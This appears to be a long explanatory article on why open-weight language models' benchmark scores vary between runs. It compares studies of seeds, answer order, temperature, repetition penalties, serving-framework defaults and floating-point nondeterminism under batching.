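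They called a question consistent if the model gave the same letter, right or wrong, in at least nine of the ten repetitions. The table shows seven of the models. Each cell lists the values for the three temperatures in order.

| Model | Standard deviation of the score, in points | Questions answered consistently |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.4 / 0.5 / 0.6 | 53% / 25% / 11% |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 0.2 / 0.4 / 0.3 | 79% / 62% / 50% |
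| deepseek-llm-7b | 0.2 / 0.4 / 0.3 | 74% / 49% / 34% |
| Granite 3.1 2B base | 0.5 / 0.6 / 0.4 | 24% / 7% / 3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 98% / 96% / 94% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-instruct | 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 96% / 91% / 87% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-instruct | 9.3 / 0.1 / 10.5 | 99% / 98% / 98% |

All standard deviations are between 0.1 and 0.7 points, except for two Mixtral values. The formula gives similar numbers. With an average $p(1-p)$ of 0.10, it gives 0.6 points for the 3,000-question version of MMLU-Redux and 0.4 points for the 5,700-question version.

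The individual answers were much less stable than the scores. Even at a temperature of 0.3, most small models answered only 50% to 80% of the questions consistently, and Granite 3.1 2B base only 24%. At 0.7, Llama-3-8B-instruct answered 38% of the questions inconsistently, but Pinhanez and colleagues measured a standard deviation of only 0.4 points in its score. Even if the answer to each of those questions were a coin flip between right and wrong, and the other answers never changed, the standard deviation on 3,000 questions would be only 0.56 points. Some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, and over thousands of questions the changes nearly cancel. Raising the temperature made the answers less consistent and also lowered the average accuracy of several models.

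The nine-out-of-ten rule is strict, so a model that answers a question inconsistently may not be guessing. A model that picks one letter 90% of the time passes the test on 74% of such questions, and one that picks it 80% of the time passes on only 38%. Consistent answers can also be wrong. At a temperature of 0.3, deepseek-llm-7b consistently gave the same wrong answer on 33% of the questions, and a tester would learn nothing new by repeating them.

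The Mixtral deviations of 9.3 and 10.5 points are hard to reconcile with the other results, because the model gave the same letter at least nine times out of ten on 98% or 99% of the questions. One failed run out of ten could produce such a deviation and leave most questions consistent, but it would have to score about 30 points lower than the others. That would pull the average about three points below the share of questions that Mixtral consistently got right. But at a temperature of 0.3, the average and that share are both 70%. The paper prints the deviations as fractions, 0.093 and 0.105, next to a 0.001 for the same model at a temperature of 0.7. The most likely explanation is a mix-up of units, since 0.093 and 0.105 percentage points are 0.0009 and 0.001 as fractions, which fits the other values. Granite 3.2 8B instruct and Granite 3.1 2B instruct also have identical figures in all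 24 cells, which is probably another mistake.

The medium-sized models, with 50 to 80 billion parameters, answered at least 87% of the questions consistently at every temperature. Pinhanez and colleagues warn that larger models may have seen more of the benchmark during training. A memorised answer has a probability close to 1, so it hardly varies, and the models' consistency may not carry over to unfamiliar questions.

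The researchers also ran small models on MedQA, a set of 1,273 five-option questions from the US medical licensing exam. Standard deviations were 0.2 to 1.5 points, larger than on MMLU-Redux, as expected for a shorter test. At a temperature of 0.3, consistency ranged from 20% for the original Llama 7B to 96% for medllama3-v20, a Llama model fine-tuned on medical data. The later conference version of the study, *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2026), defines small models as those with up to 10 billion parameters and reports that their consistency is typically 50% to 85%.

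### Five seeds compared with ten option orders

*SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) presents an NVIDIA framework that runs each model repeatedly under slightly different conditions, and uses it to test seeds and option orders on the same models. The seed test used five seeds at a temperature of 0.7, with one fixed prompt and up to 1,024 tokens per answer. The order test put all the right answers at A, then all at B, and so on. It needed ten runs on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with 12,032 questions and up to ten options per question.

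The table gives the lowest and highest MMLU-Pro scores for five of the nine models. The last column shows how often two runs with different seeds chose the same option.

| Model | Range over 5 seeds | Range over 10 answer positions | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 405B | 72.6–72.9 | 70.5–75.3 | 83.3% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 65.6–67.1 | 63.7–69.9 | 74.8% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 44.1–46.2 | 41.1–51.6 | 54.4% |
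| Mistral Nemo 12B | 35.8–40.9 | 34.0–46.6 | 47.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 44.4–44.9 | 38.5–52.2 | 92.5% |

Changing the position of the answers moved every model's score several points more than changing the seed did. Qwen2 7B was the most extreme case, with scores that differed by half a point across seeds and by nearly 14 points across answer positions. A tester who ran this model with five seeds and one option order would get nearly the same score each time, but that score would depend heavily on the order. Qwen2 7B was the smallest of the nine models and had the highest agreement between seeds, so small size alone doesn't make a model inconsistent.

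The agreement rate limits the spread that independent draws can cause. If a run answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the chance that one of two runs gets it right and the other gets it wrong is $2p(1-p)$, and the two runs always disagree when that happens. So if two runs disagree on a share $d$ of the questions, the average $p(1-p)$ is at most $d/2$. For Llama-3.1 405B, $d$ is 0.167, which limits the standard deviation on MMLU-Pro to about 0.3 points, including the slight increase from averaging over the test's 14 subjects. Five runs typically span a little over two standard deviations, so the observed range of 0.3 points is well within the limit.

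Mistral Nemo's range of 5.1 points and Llama-3.1 8B's range of 2.1 points are both wider than independent draws would normally produce. Even if every question were a coin flip, the standard deviation would be about 0.5 points, and five runs would usually span a little over one point. Sharing random numbers across questions could widen the range. So could the model getting stuck in a loop and never giving a letter more often in some runs than in others. Nalbandyan and colleagues mention occasional loops, and they single out Mistral Nemo as the exception, but they do not identify a cause.

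On AGIEval, a collection of 2,340 questions from exams such as the SAT and LSAT, scores for eight of the nine models varied by 0.5 to 3.0 points across seeds, and Mistral Nemo's varied by 8.4. On MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems without answer options, scores varied by 0.8 to 3.4 points, not much more than on the multiple-choice tests. The models' answers were less consistent on MATH, however, with between 34% and 75% of answer pairs agreeing. Predictions were identical across seeds for 85% of the easiest problems and 30% of the hardest.

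### One seed repeated sixteen times

Zhu and colleagues made the stronger claim that the seed is a critical factor. They picked 16 random seeds, ran each DeepSeek model 16 times with every seed, and averaged the 16 runs. The averages differed between seeds by much more than two repetitions of the baseline differed from each other. This comparison is misleading, because the baseline scores are averages over 64 runs with fresh random numbers, while repeating a seed adds little new randomness.

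With a fixed seed, most repetitions of a question should produce the same text. Zhu and colleagues tested 48 combinations of seed and benchmark per model. For the two smaller models, the average score stopped changing after the first or second repetition in every combination, so averaging 16 runs gave no more information than one or two. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the average was still changing at the sixteenth run in 44 of the 48 combinations, probably because small numerical differences on the hardware can change a token even with the same seed.

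The table compares the two kinds of runs on GPQA Diamond, using the individual scores in the paper's appendix. The last column shows the expected standard deviation of an average of 16 independent runs, which is a quarter of the single-run value.

| DeepSeek model | 64 single runs, range | Standard deviation | 16 seed averages, range | Standard deviation | Expected if the 16 runs were independent |
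|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 34.3–48.0 | 3.1 | 36.1–46.0 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 7B | 47.0–63.6 | 3.2 | 51.0–58.6 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 14B | 55.6–65.2 | 2.2 | 58.8–64.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 32B | 61.1–75.8 | 2.3 | 65.0–68.9 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The seed averages vary two to three times as much as averages of 16 independent runs would, but less than single runs. Each average is about as informative as two to four independent runs, so single runs are the better comparison, and by that comparison the seeds show no special influence. The baseline comparison is also consistent with chance. Two averages of 64 independent runs should typically differ by about half a point on GPQA Diamond, and Zhu and colleagues measured differences of 0.1 to 0.7 points.

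The fixed-seed runs also give a rough test of the shared-draw effect, because all questions in a run had the same seed. If sharing draws had much effect on long answers, the two smaller models' seed averages, which contain only one or two distinct runs, should vary more than single runs with fresh random numbers. They vary less, which is consistent with the expectation that long reasoning dilutes the effect.

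A seed that raises one model's score does not reliably raise another's. Seed 26486 gave the 7B model its best GPQA Diamond average, 58.6, and the 32B model its worst, 65.0. With seed 23242, the 1.5B model scored 46.0, well above its second-best result of 42.4, but the 14B model scored almost exactly its overall average. Seed 13839 was the best of the 16 for the 32B model and the second worst for the 14B model.

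Zhu and colleagues also found that a smaller model with a favourable seed can match or beat a larger one. In their data this happens on the mathematics tests, but not on GPQA Diamond. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition paper with no answer options, the 7B model averaged 65.0 with seed 7716, and the 14B model averaged 62.7 with the same seed. The paper has only 30 questions, so each answer is worth 3.3 points. On GPQA Diamond, the four models' ranges of seed averages don't overlap, though the 7B model's best average (58.6) is just below the 14B model's worst (58.8).

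Single-run scores of the 7B and 14B models overlap on GPQA Diamond. The 7B model scored 63.6 in its best run and the 14B model scored 55.6 in its worst, although the 14B model's long-run average is 6.6 points higher. If a tester ran each model once, the 7B model would score higher about one time in twenty.

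## What have default temperature and penalty settings done to scores?

Temperature and the repetition penalty change a model's average score, so averaging repeated runs does not cancel their effect as it does the variation between seeds. On MMLU questions, raising the temperature to 1.0 has lowered the scores of instruction-tuned models of about 70 billion parameters by less than three points, and those of small models without instruction tuning by up to 17. Ollama's former default repetition penalty of 1.1 changed GPQA Diamond scores by about two points at most, but it lowered one model's score on school mathematics by nearly 12 points.

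### Temperature and average accuracy

Pinhanez and colleagues also recorded each model's average accuracy over the ten runs at each temperature in their repetition study. The table gives the MMLU-Redux averages, in percent, for nine of the models. Base models have only been pretrained, while instruct models have also been trained to follow instructions and hold conversations.

| Model | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | Change from 0.3 to 1.0 |
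|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 59.0 | 52.0 | 42.8 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 64.5 | 63.4 | 61.6 | −2.9 |
| Granite 3.1 8B base | 57.5 | 53.5 | 46.2 | −11.3 |
| Granite 3.1 8B instruct | 64.0 | 62.4 | 59.2 | −4.8 |
| Granite 3.1 2B base | 46.5 | 39.4 | 33.1 | −13.4 |
| deepseek-llm-7b | 48.5 | 47.8 | 46.5 | −2.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-instruct | 70.0 | 68.7 | 67.9 | −2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-instruct | 82.6 | 82.5 | 82.3 | −0.3 |
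| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5 | 80.5 | 80.5 | 0.0 |

The small models' scores varied by less than a point from run to run, so chance can't explain a 16-point drop. Changing the temperature can also reverse a ranking. At a temperature of 0.3, the Llama-3-8B base model beats deepseek-llm-7b by 10.5 points, but at 1.0 it trails by 3.7.

Results were similar on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The fine-tuned medllama3-v20 went from 73.6% to 73.0% accuracy, while the Llama-3-8B base model fell from 51.2% at temperature 0.3 to 47.2% at 0.7 and 24.2% at 1.0. The table's entry for Llama-3-8B-instruct at 0.3 is probably a misprint, since it has the same accuracy and standard deviation as the base model's entry at 0.7.

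Temperature's effect on scores depends on how concentrated a model's probabilities are. On the nitrogen question, sampling picks A 93% of the time at a temperature of 0.3, 70% at 0.7 and 59% at 1.0. Suppose a second model gives A a logit of 9.0 and the other letters the same logits as before. It picks A 99.8% of the time even at 1.0, so lowering the temperature can barely improve its accuracy. Temperature also makes little difference when a model strongly favours a wrong answer, because it gets the question wrong at every usual temperature. Llama-3.3-70B, whose answers hardly varied between runs, had the same average score at all three temperatures.

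Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this concentration with a number they call the branching factor. For each token in an answer they take the entropy of the model's probabilities, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. They average it over the $N$ tokens and raise $e$ to the result:

$$B = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} H_t\right), \qquad H_t = -\sum_i p_{t,i} \ln p_{t,i}$$

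The branching factor is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. It is 2.8 for the four letters of the nitrogen question at temperature 1, and 1.01 for the second model's letters. In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, base models typically had a branching factor two to five times that of their instruction-tuned versions, and the gap could be tenfold at the start of an answer, for example 12 against 1.2. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), which asked models to pick a number, also found lower entropy after instruction tuning in every pair of models it compared.

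Pinhanez and colleagues cut the output off after three tokens in their test, so the start of the answer matters most. A base model may give some probability to words and line breaks that are not answer letters. A higher temperature makes these more likely, and if the model produces them, it has no room left for a letter. This probably accounts for part of the base models' losses, although the study does not separate missing letters from wrong ones.

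### The same models when they reason first

When a model reasons before it answers, temperature affects every token of the reasoning. Yang and colleagues tested five models on the science and mathematics subjects of MMLU, using step-by-step reasoning and five worked examples in the prompt. Scores are in percent.

| Model | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9 | Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.9 | Temperature 1.0, top-p 1.0 |
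|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78.5 | 77.5 | 75.9 |
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 78.0 | 72.0 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.3 | 62.7 | 59.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.0 | 57.5 | 50.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 54.0 | 47.0 | 37.0 |

The first column has the values that Meta ships with its small Llama 3.2 instruct models, and the last has vLLM's fallback values. If Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ships with the same settings file, a tester who starts vLLM with the option to ignore that file could lose about 12 points without directly changing any decoding setting. A little under half of that loss comes from the change in temperature, and the rest comes from dropping the top-p cut-off.

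Yang and colleagues conclude that decoding settings change the scores of instruction-tuned models by less than 10%, but in their own table Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct loses 12.5 points, or 20% of its original score. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the 8B figures have margins of about four to five points. A similar model lost 2.9 points in the IBM study. The difference in answer length may explain why the losses differ, but the two studies also used different questions and cut-offs.

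Longer reasoning does not always lead to a larger drop in score. The DeepSeek model, which writes the longest chains of reasoning, lost less than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its branching factor was also lower than that of an ordinary instruct model at every answer length Yang and colleagues compared.

### Why earlier studies found little effect

*The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Renze and Guven, 2024) is often cited for the view that temperature hardly matters on multiple-choice tests. Renze and Guven gave nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and two Llama 2 models, a 100-question exam drawn from ten question sets. Each model took the exam ten times at each temperature from 0.0 to 1.0, and none showed a statistically significant change in accuracy. GPT-3.5 also took a 1,000-question version, again without a significant change (p = 0.40).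 Above a temperature of 1.0, its accuracy on the 100-question exam dropped quickly and reached zero at about 1.6, where the text no longer made sense.

Renze and Guven's test was too weak to rule out small losses. They compared the temperatures as if each had been run on a separate group of questions. With 100 questions that a model mostly gets either always right or always wrong, the average of one group has a standard error of up to five points, so a loss of three points, like that of Llama-3-8B-instruct in the IBM study, would be hard to detect. They mention a gradual, non-significant decline for most models. Their least stable model, Llama 2 7B, often gave answers in the wrong format.

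Song and colleagues compared greedy decoding with 32 sampled runs at temperature 1.0 on MMLU-Redux, with reasoning. Six of seven models scored lower on average with sampling, by 0.2 to 2.7 points. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored higher, averaging 50.7% with sampling against 47.8% with greedy decoding. The 2.7-point drop, for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, is doubtful because the paper gives the model's greedy score as 64.4% in one table and 61.0% in another. If the lower figure is correct, the model scored slightly higher with sampling.

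The same models' scores fell much more on open-ended tasks. Qwen2-7B-Instruct fell from 83.5% to 72.0% on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, and from 67.7% to 48.2% on the programming test HumanEval. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose score had risen on MMLU-Redux, fell from 58.5% to 31.8% on HumanEval.

An average score can barely change with temperature while results on individual questions change in both directions. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) tested four open-weight models on code, mathematics and multiple-choice reasoning about other people's beliefs, typically drawing 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Nearly every question followed one of two curves. If greedy decoding solved the question, the chance of a correct answer started at 1 and fell as the temperature rose. If greedy decoding failed, the chance started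 at 0, rose to a peak and then fell.

The nitrogen probabilities produce both curves. With A as the right answer, the chance of being correct falls from 1 at temperature 0 to 0.93 at 0.3 and 0.59 at 1.0. If B were the right answer, the chance would rise from 0 to 0.06 at 0.3, 0.26 at 1.0 and 0.28 at 2.0, then fall towards 0.25, the level of random guessing. If a test has enough questions where the model's top choice is wrong, the average score can hold steady as the temperature rises, or even improve, as Llama-3-8B-Instruct's did. Renze and Guven found a related effect on two of their ten question sets, where results for single problems changed significantly with temperature but the averages stayed similar.

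Tests of newer models on benchmarks other than MMLU and GPQA also show stable averages. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures 0 and 1 on 1,094 questions that test knowledge of rare facts. The share of complete answers changed by less than half a point for four open-weight models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma-4-31B. On *ClosureBench* (2026), a 960-item reasoning benchmark, overall accuracy changed by less than a point for four models. But on the paired items where the right answer depends on a changed assumption, DeepSeek Pro lost 16.3 points.

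### Temperatures above 1.0

No framework in the earlier table of fallback values defaults to a temperature above 1.0, so testers have to set higher temperatures explicitly. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, ran 13 small open-weight models at 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 on 50 MMLU-Pro questions. The models reasoned before answering, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. Between 0.7 and 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points and the other seven lost at most 10. Only Llama-3.1-8B had already lost much at 1.0, about 8 points. It also fell furthest of the instruct models in Yang and colleagues' table.

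Across the six models, the share of incorrect answers that hit the token limit or contained no readable answer rose by 26 to 78 points, while the share of readable wrong answers stayed flat or fell. Every cut-off answer sampled from Llama-3.1-8B at 1.3 had broken down into incoherent text. A tester can therefore notice the problem without an answer key by counting outputs that hit the limit or contain no letter.

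Cut-offs such as top-p and min-p helped only after this breakdown had begun. At temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, the largest gain over plain sampling on six stable models was 3.3 points, and almost every difference was three points or less in either direction. At 1.3, every cut-off raised the accuracy of the fragile models, and the best one brought each model back to within six points of its score at 0.7. Swapping the order in which the cut-off and the temperature were applied changed accuracy by at most four points at 0.7 and 1.0.

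The test used 50 questions, all from business, the first category in the file, so each question is worth two points. When La Rosa repeated the comparison on three models with 50 questions from all 14 categories, Llama-3.1-8B again lost far more than the others. The six-to-seven split is therefore less certain than the kind of failure.

### How a repetition penalty changes an answer

At each step, a framework that applies a repetition penalty:

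1. collects the tokens in the penalty's window, which is the last 64 tokens by default in Ollama and the whole text in transformers;
2. looks up the current logit of each token in that set;
3. divides the logit by the penalty θ if it is positive and multiplies it by θ if it is negative;
4. passes the changed logits on to the cut-offs, temperature and draw, or picks the highest one.

$$z_i' = \begin{cases} z_i / \theta & \text{if } z_i > 0 \\ z_i \cdot \theta & \text{if } z_i \le 0 \end{cases}$$

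The penalty divides positive logits but multiplies negative ones, because dividing a negative logit would raise it. Dividing −2.0 by 1.1 gives −1.8, while multiplying gives −2.2. A token that appears ten times in the window gets the same penalty as one that appears once.

Suppose options A and B lead with logits of 20.0 and 19.0, and the penalty is 1.1. The result depends on which of the two letters is in the window:

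| Letters in the window | Logit of A | Logit of B | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20.0 | 19.0 | A |
| Both | 18.2 | 17.3 | A |
| Only A | 18.2 | 19.0 | B |
| Only B | 20.0 | 17.3 | A |

When both letters are in the window, their order stays the same and the gap narrows from 1.0 to 0.9. When only A, the model's preferred answer, is in the window, it loses. A penalty of 1.2, which *LZ Penalty* (2025) still describes as a standard value, would lower A to 16.7.

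The penalty's effect also depends on how high the logits are, even though adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. Adding 17 to every logit in the nitrogen question gives 20.0, 19.2, 18.2 and 17.5, and A keeps its probability of 0.59. If only A is in the window, a penalty of 1.1 lowers its original logit from 3.0 to 2.7 and its probability to 0.52. After the shift, the same penalty lowers A's logit from 20.0 to 18.2 and its probability to 0.19. The same penalty can therefore have very different effects on two models that give an answer the same probability, so a tester can't predict the damage from the penalty's value alone.

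Which answer letters the penalty lowers depends on whether it counts prompt tokens. In the version that Song and colleagues describe, as in the transformers library, the whole prompt counts, so the penalty normally lowers all four letters together. With a 64-token window that includes the prompt, the effect depends on the length of the options. If each option is about 25 tokens long and the model answers at once, the window includes the letters C and D but not A and B, so the penalty favours A and B. If the model reasons first, the window holds its last sentences, so the penalty is most likely to lower the letter it has just argued for.

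In Song and colleagues' experiment, changing the repetition penalty hardly affected Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU score. Its GSM8K score was best at a penalty of 0.9, which makes repetition more likely, and fell as the penalty rose. Mathematical reasoning has to repeat the numbers in the question, and a penalty makes those tokens less likely.

### Five frameworks against transformers

*The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) is the most direct measurement of how a framework's defaults change scores. It compares five programs for serving models (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, Ollama and LMDeploy), with transformers as the reference. It tests five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on GPQA Diamond, GSM8K, the factual question set SimpleQA Verified and the programming test LiveCodeBench.

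To keep the conditions as equal as they could, Pape and colleagues ran everything on a single Nvidia H100 graphics card, with the same 16-bit weights, one question at a time and greedy decoding. They applied the chat template themselves so that no framework would add its own. They ran each combination with twelve seeds, but greedy decoding makes no random draws, so most combinations gave the same score all twelve times. The twelve runs are therefore little help in estimating the uncertainty from having only 198 questions.

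The table shows the lowest and highest GPQA Diamond score for each model, in percent, and compares the gap with the one on GSM8K.

| Model | Lowest on GPQA Diamond | Highest on GPQA Diamond | Gap on GPQA Diamond | Gap on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 34.81 (vLLM) | 38.89 (llama.cpp) | 4.08 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.22 (Ollama) | 25.76 (LMDeploy, vLLM) | 3.54 | 10.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 40.15 (vLLM) | 45.45 (transformers, Ollama) | 5.30 | 0.09 |
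| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 27.27 (Ollama) | 35.86 (LMDeploy) | 8.59 | 16.60 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 69.28 (vLLM) | 72.73 (SGLang) | 3.45 | 0.38 |

The GPQA Diamond gaps amount to between 7 and 17 questions. Part of each gap comes from small numerical differences between the frameworks, which remain even when all settings match. Rankings mostly stayed the same. One exception was on GPQA Diamond, where Qwen3 4B beat the DeepSeek model by five questions under transformers and lost by one under LMDeploy.

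To find the causes, Pape and colleagues changed one feature at a time for three of the models, and two of Ollama's defaults stood out. The version they used, 0.13.5, applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which Ollama has since dropped. It also added a beginning-of-sequence token, which marks the start of a text, to the front of the prompt, even though they had set Ollama's "raw" option. The chat templates of Llama 3.1 and the DeepSeek model already contain this token, so those models received it twice.

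| Model and test | Ollama with its defaults | Penalty set to 1.0 | Extra start token removed | transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPQA Diamond | 22.22 | 24.24 | 26.77 | 24.75 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, GPQA Diamond | 27.27 | 28.79 | 29.29 | 33.33 |
| Qwen3 4B, GPQA Diamond | 37.88 | 37.88 | does not apply | 35.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 74.30 | 75.97 | 82.64 | 84.23 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, GSM8K | 61.87 | 73.54 | 69.22 | 78.47 |
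| Qwen3 4B, GSM8K | 90.75 | 90.75 | does not apply | 90.83 |

On GPQA Diamond, switching off the penalty raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 2.02 points (a net gain of four questions) and the DeepSeek model's by 1.52 points (three questions). Turning off an Ollama speed optimisation that should not affect answers moved the DeepSeek model's score by 3.54 points, more than switching off the penalty did. The penalty's effect on this test is therefore too small to separate from other sources of variation.

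Removing the extra start token raised Llama 3.1 8B's GPQA Diamond score more, by 4.55 points or nine questions. But Llama's scores of 22% to 27% are all close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the score of a model that guessed on all 198 questions would typically vary by about three points from run to run. On GSM8K, where Llama answers most questions correctly, removing the token raised the score by 8.34 points, which is much stronger evidence that the duplicate lowers scores. LMDeploy also added a second start token for the DeepSeek model. Removing it raised that model's GSM8K score by 4.70 points and left its GPQA Diamond score unchanged.

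Qwen3 4B scored the same with and without the penalty on both tests, although some of its individual answers differed. The penalty may do little harm to this model's accuracy. Or the model may have run on Ollama's own engine, which probably ignored penalties at the time, in which case something else changed the answers.

On GSM8K, the penalty lowered the DeepSeek model's score by 11.67 points, or about 154 problems. This model writes long chains of reasoning that repeat the same numbers, so the penalty has many chances to cause errors. Removing only the extra token raised the score by 7.35 points. The gains from removing the penalty and removing the token add up to 19 points, more than the 16.6-point gap between Ollama and transformers, so they probably overlap. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two gains add up to 10.0 points, almost exactly its gap of 9.9.

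### Where the 16.6 points come from

Pape and colleagues report in their abstract that the choice of framework can shift scores by up to 16.6 percentage points. That gap comes from the DeepSeek model on GSM8K, which scored 78.47% with transformers and 61.87% with Ollama. The largest gap on GPQA Diamond, the only multiple-choice test of the four, was 8.59 points, so the 16.6-point figure would overstate the effect they measured on multiple-choice questions.

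Three of the five models differed by less than half a point between frameworks on GSM8K, so a large gap isn't typical of mathematics either. The large gaps appeared only for the two models whose templates contain a start token, and most of the difference comes from two Ollama defaults that a tester can correct. The gap on GSM8K stayed nearly the same when Pape and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so it was not a side effect of greedy decoding.

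The best and worst runs in Zhu and colleagues' seed data also differ by 16.6 points, but only by coincidence. That gap comes from random sampling within one framework, while Pape and colleagues compared frameworks without sampling.

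## Why can identical settings still give different answers?

Temperature 0 and a fixed seed determine how a framework picks a token from the logits, but the logits can still differ slightly between two runs with the same weights and prompt. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the framework picks, and the model then continues from different text. This rarely changes a multiple-choice answer when the model writes only the letter. When the model reasons at length first, scores from greedy decoding can vary about as much as scores from sampling.

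### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16, a 16-bit format in which many testers run open-weight models. Just above 1.0, the numbers BF16 can store are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first and then 1.0 gives 1.0078, but adding them to 1.0 one at a time gives 1.0 because each is rounded away.

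- Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1.0 gives 1.0043. This is closer to 1.0078 than to 1.0, so the total is 1.0078.
- Adding 0.0016 to 1.0 first gives 1.0016, which rounds to 1.0. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which rounds to 1.0 again.

FP16, another 16-bit format, has steps one eighth as large. FP32 uses 32 bits and gives the same total in both orders here. The precision therefore determines how much a change of order matters. The order itself depends on how the graphics card (GPU) splits up each sum, which can change with:

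- the batch size, meaning the number of questions the framework processes together. Kernels, the small programs that a GPU runs for each operation, split small and large batches differently.
- the GPU type. According to Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, frameworks use different kernels on different GPUs, and NVIDIA's generations also round differently inside their matrix circuits.
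- the number of GPUs that share the model.
- prefix caching, in which the framework stores its calculations for the start of a prompt and reuses them for the next prompt that starts the same way. It then processes only the remainder, as a separate piece.

### How rounding changes a token

Suppose the two most likely next tokens, A and B, have logits of 20.125 and 20.0 in BF16. BF16 stores numbers between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125, so A leads by one step. Ignoring other tokens, A has a probability of 53%. If the same question runs in a larger batch, A's logit may come out one step lower and B's one step higher. B then has the 53% probability, and greedy decoding picks it instead of A.

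Yuan and colleagues recorded two greedy runs that chose different words. In one, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so the model wrote "know". In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it wrote "have". The first pair of probabilities corresponds to a logit gap of 0.125, which is one BF16 step if the logits were between 16 and 32.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how close a model's top two logits have to be for batching to change its top choice. They ran the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on the same texts, first one at a time and then in batches of 32, and compared its top choice at 32,640 positions. In FP16, the choice changed at 62 positions. The top two logits were less than 0.05 apart at all 62, but at only 4.3% of positions overall. In a separate comparison of number formats, the choice changed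 320 times in BF16, 45 times in FP16 and never in FP32.

In BF16, 99.9% of the changes in the gap between the top two logits were at most 0.375. If errors are similar in other models, the answer to the nitrogen question is very unlikely to change, because A leads by 0.8.

Batch size made no difference to the BF16 results with texts of 512 tokens, but with 384 tokens it did at batch sizes of 8 and 16. A tester who checked only the 512-token texts could wrongly conclude that the set-up always repeats its answers.

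Sampling with a fixed seed can also give different answers, because the random number stays the same but the token probabilities can shift slightly between runs. If the probability of token A is 0.591 in one run and 0.589 in the next, a draw of 0.590 selects A the first time and token B the second.

### A thousand identical requests

In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab published the best-known demonstration that identical settings can give different answers, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times.

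All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Other splits followed. When the researchers replaced the kernels with versions that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 texts matched.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to the timing of parallel threads on the GPU. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this timing doesn't affect the calculations a model needs to generate text, because repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result. It attributes the variation to the batch, which changes because a server groups whatever requests arrive together. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's experiment supports this explanation, since running a text alone twice never changed a token.

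The same can happen on a private machine with no other users. A benchmark script usually sends many questions at once, and the framework adds a waiting question to the batch each time an answer finishes. Small timing differences can therefore put a question in a different batch on the second run.

### Why one-letter answers are less exposed

When a model answers with a single letter, rounding can change the answer only if the top two letters are almost equally probable. If their logits differ by 0.375 and no other token is likely, their probabilities are 59% and 41%, and rounding is very unlikely to change any clearer preference. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) attributes this to the shape of the softmax function, which makes a small change in a logit affect a probability noticeably near 50% but very little near 0% or 100%. Raising a token's logit by 0.1, for example, moves a probability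 of 50% to 52.5%, but one of 99% only to 99.1%.

The longer an answer is, the more likely rounding is to change its text. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) measured how often batching changed a token in five open-weight models on mathematics and programming tasks. They counted tokens only up to the first difference, because after that the model is continuing a different text. Batching changed between 0.3% and 1.3% of these tokens, and 0.48% for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

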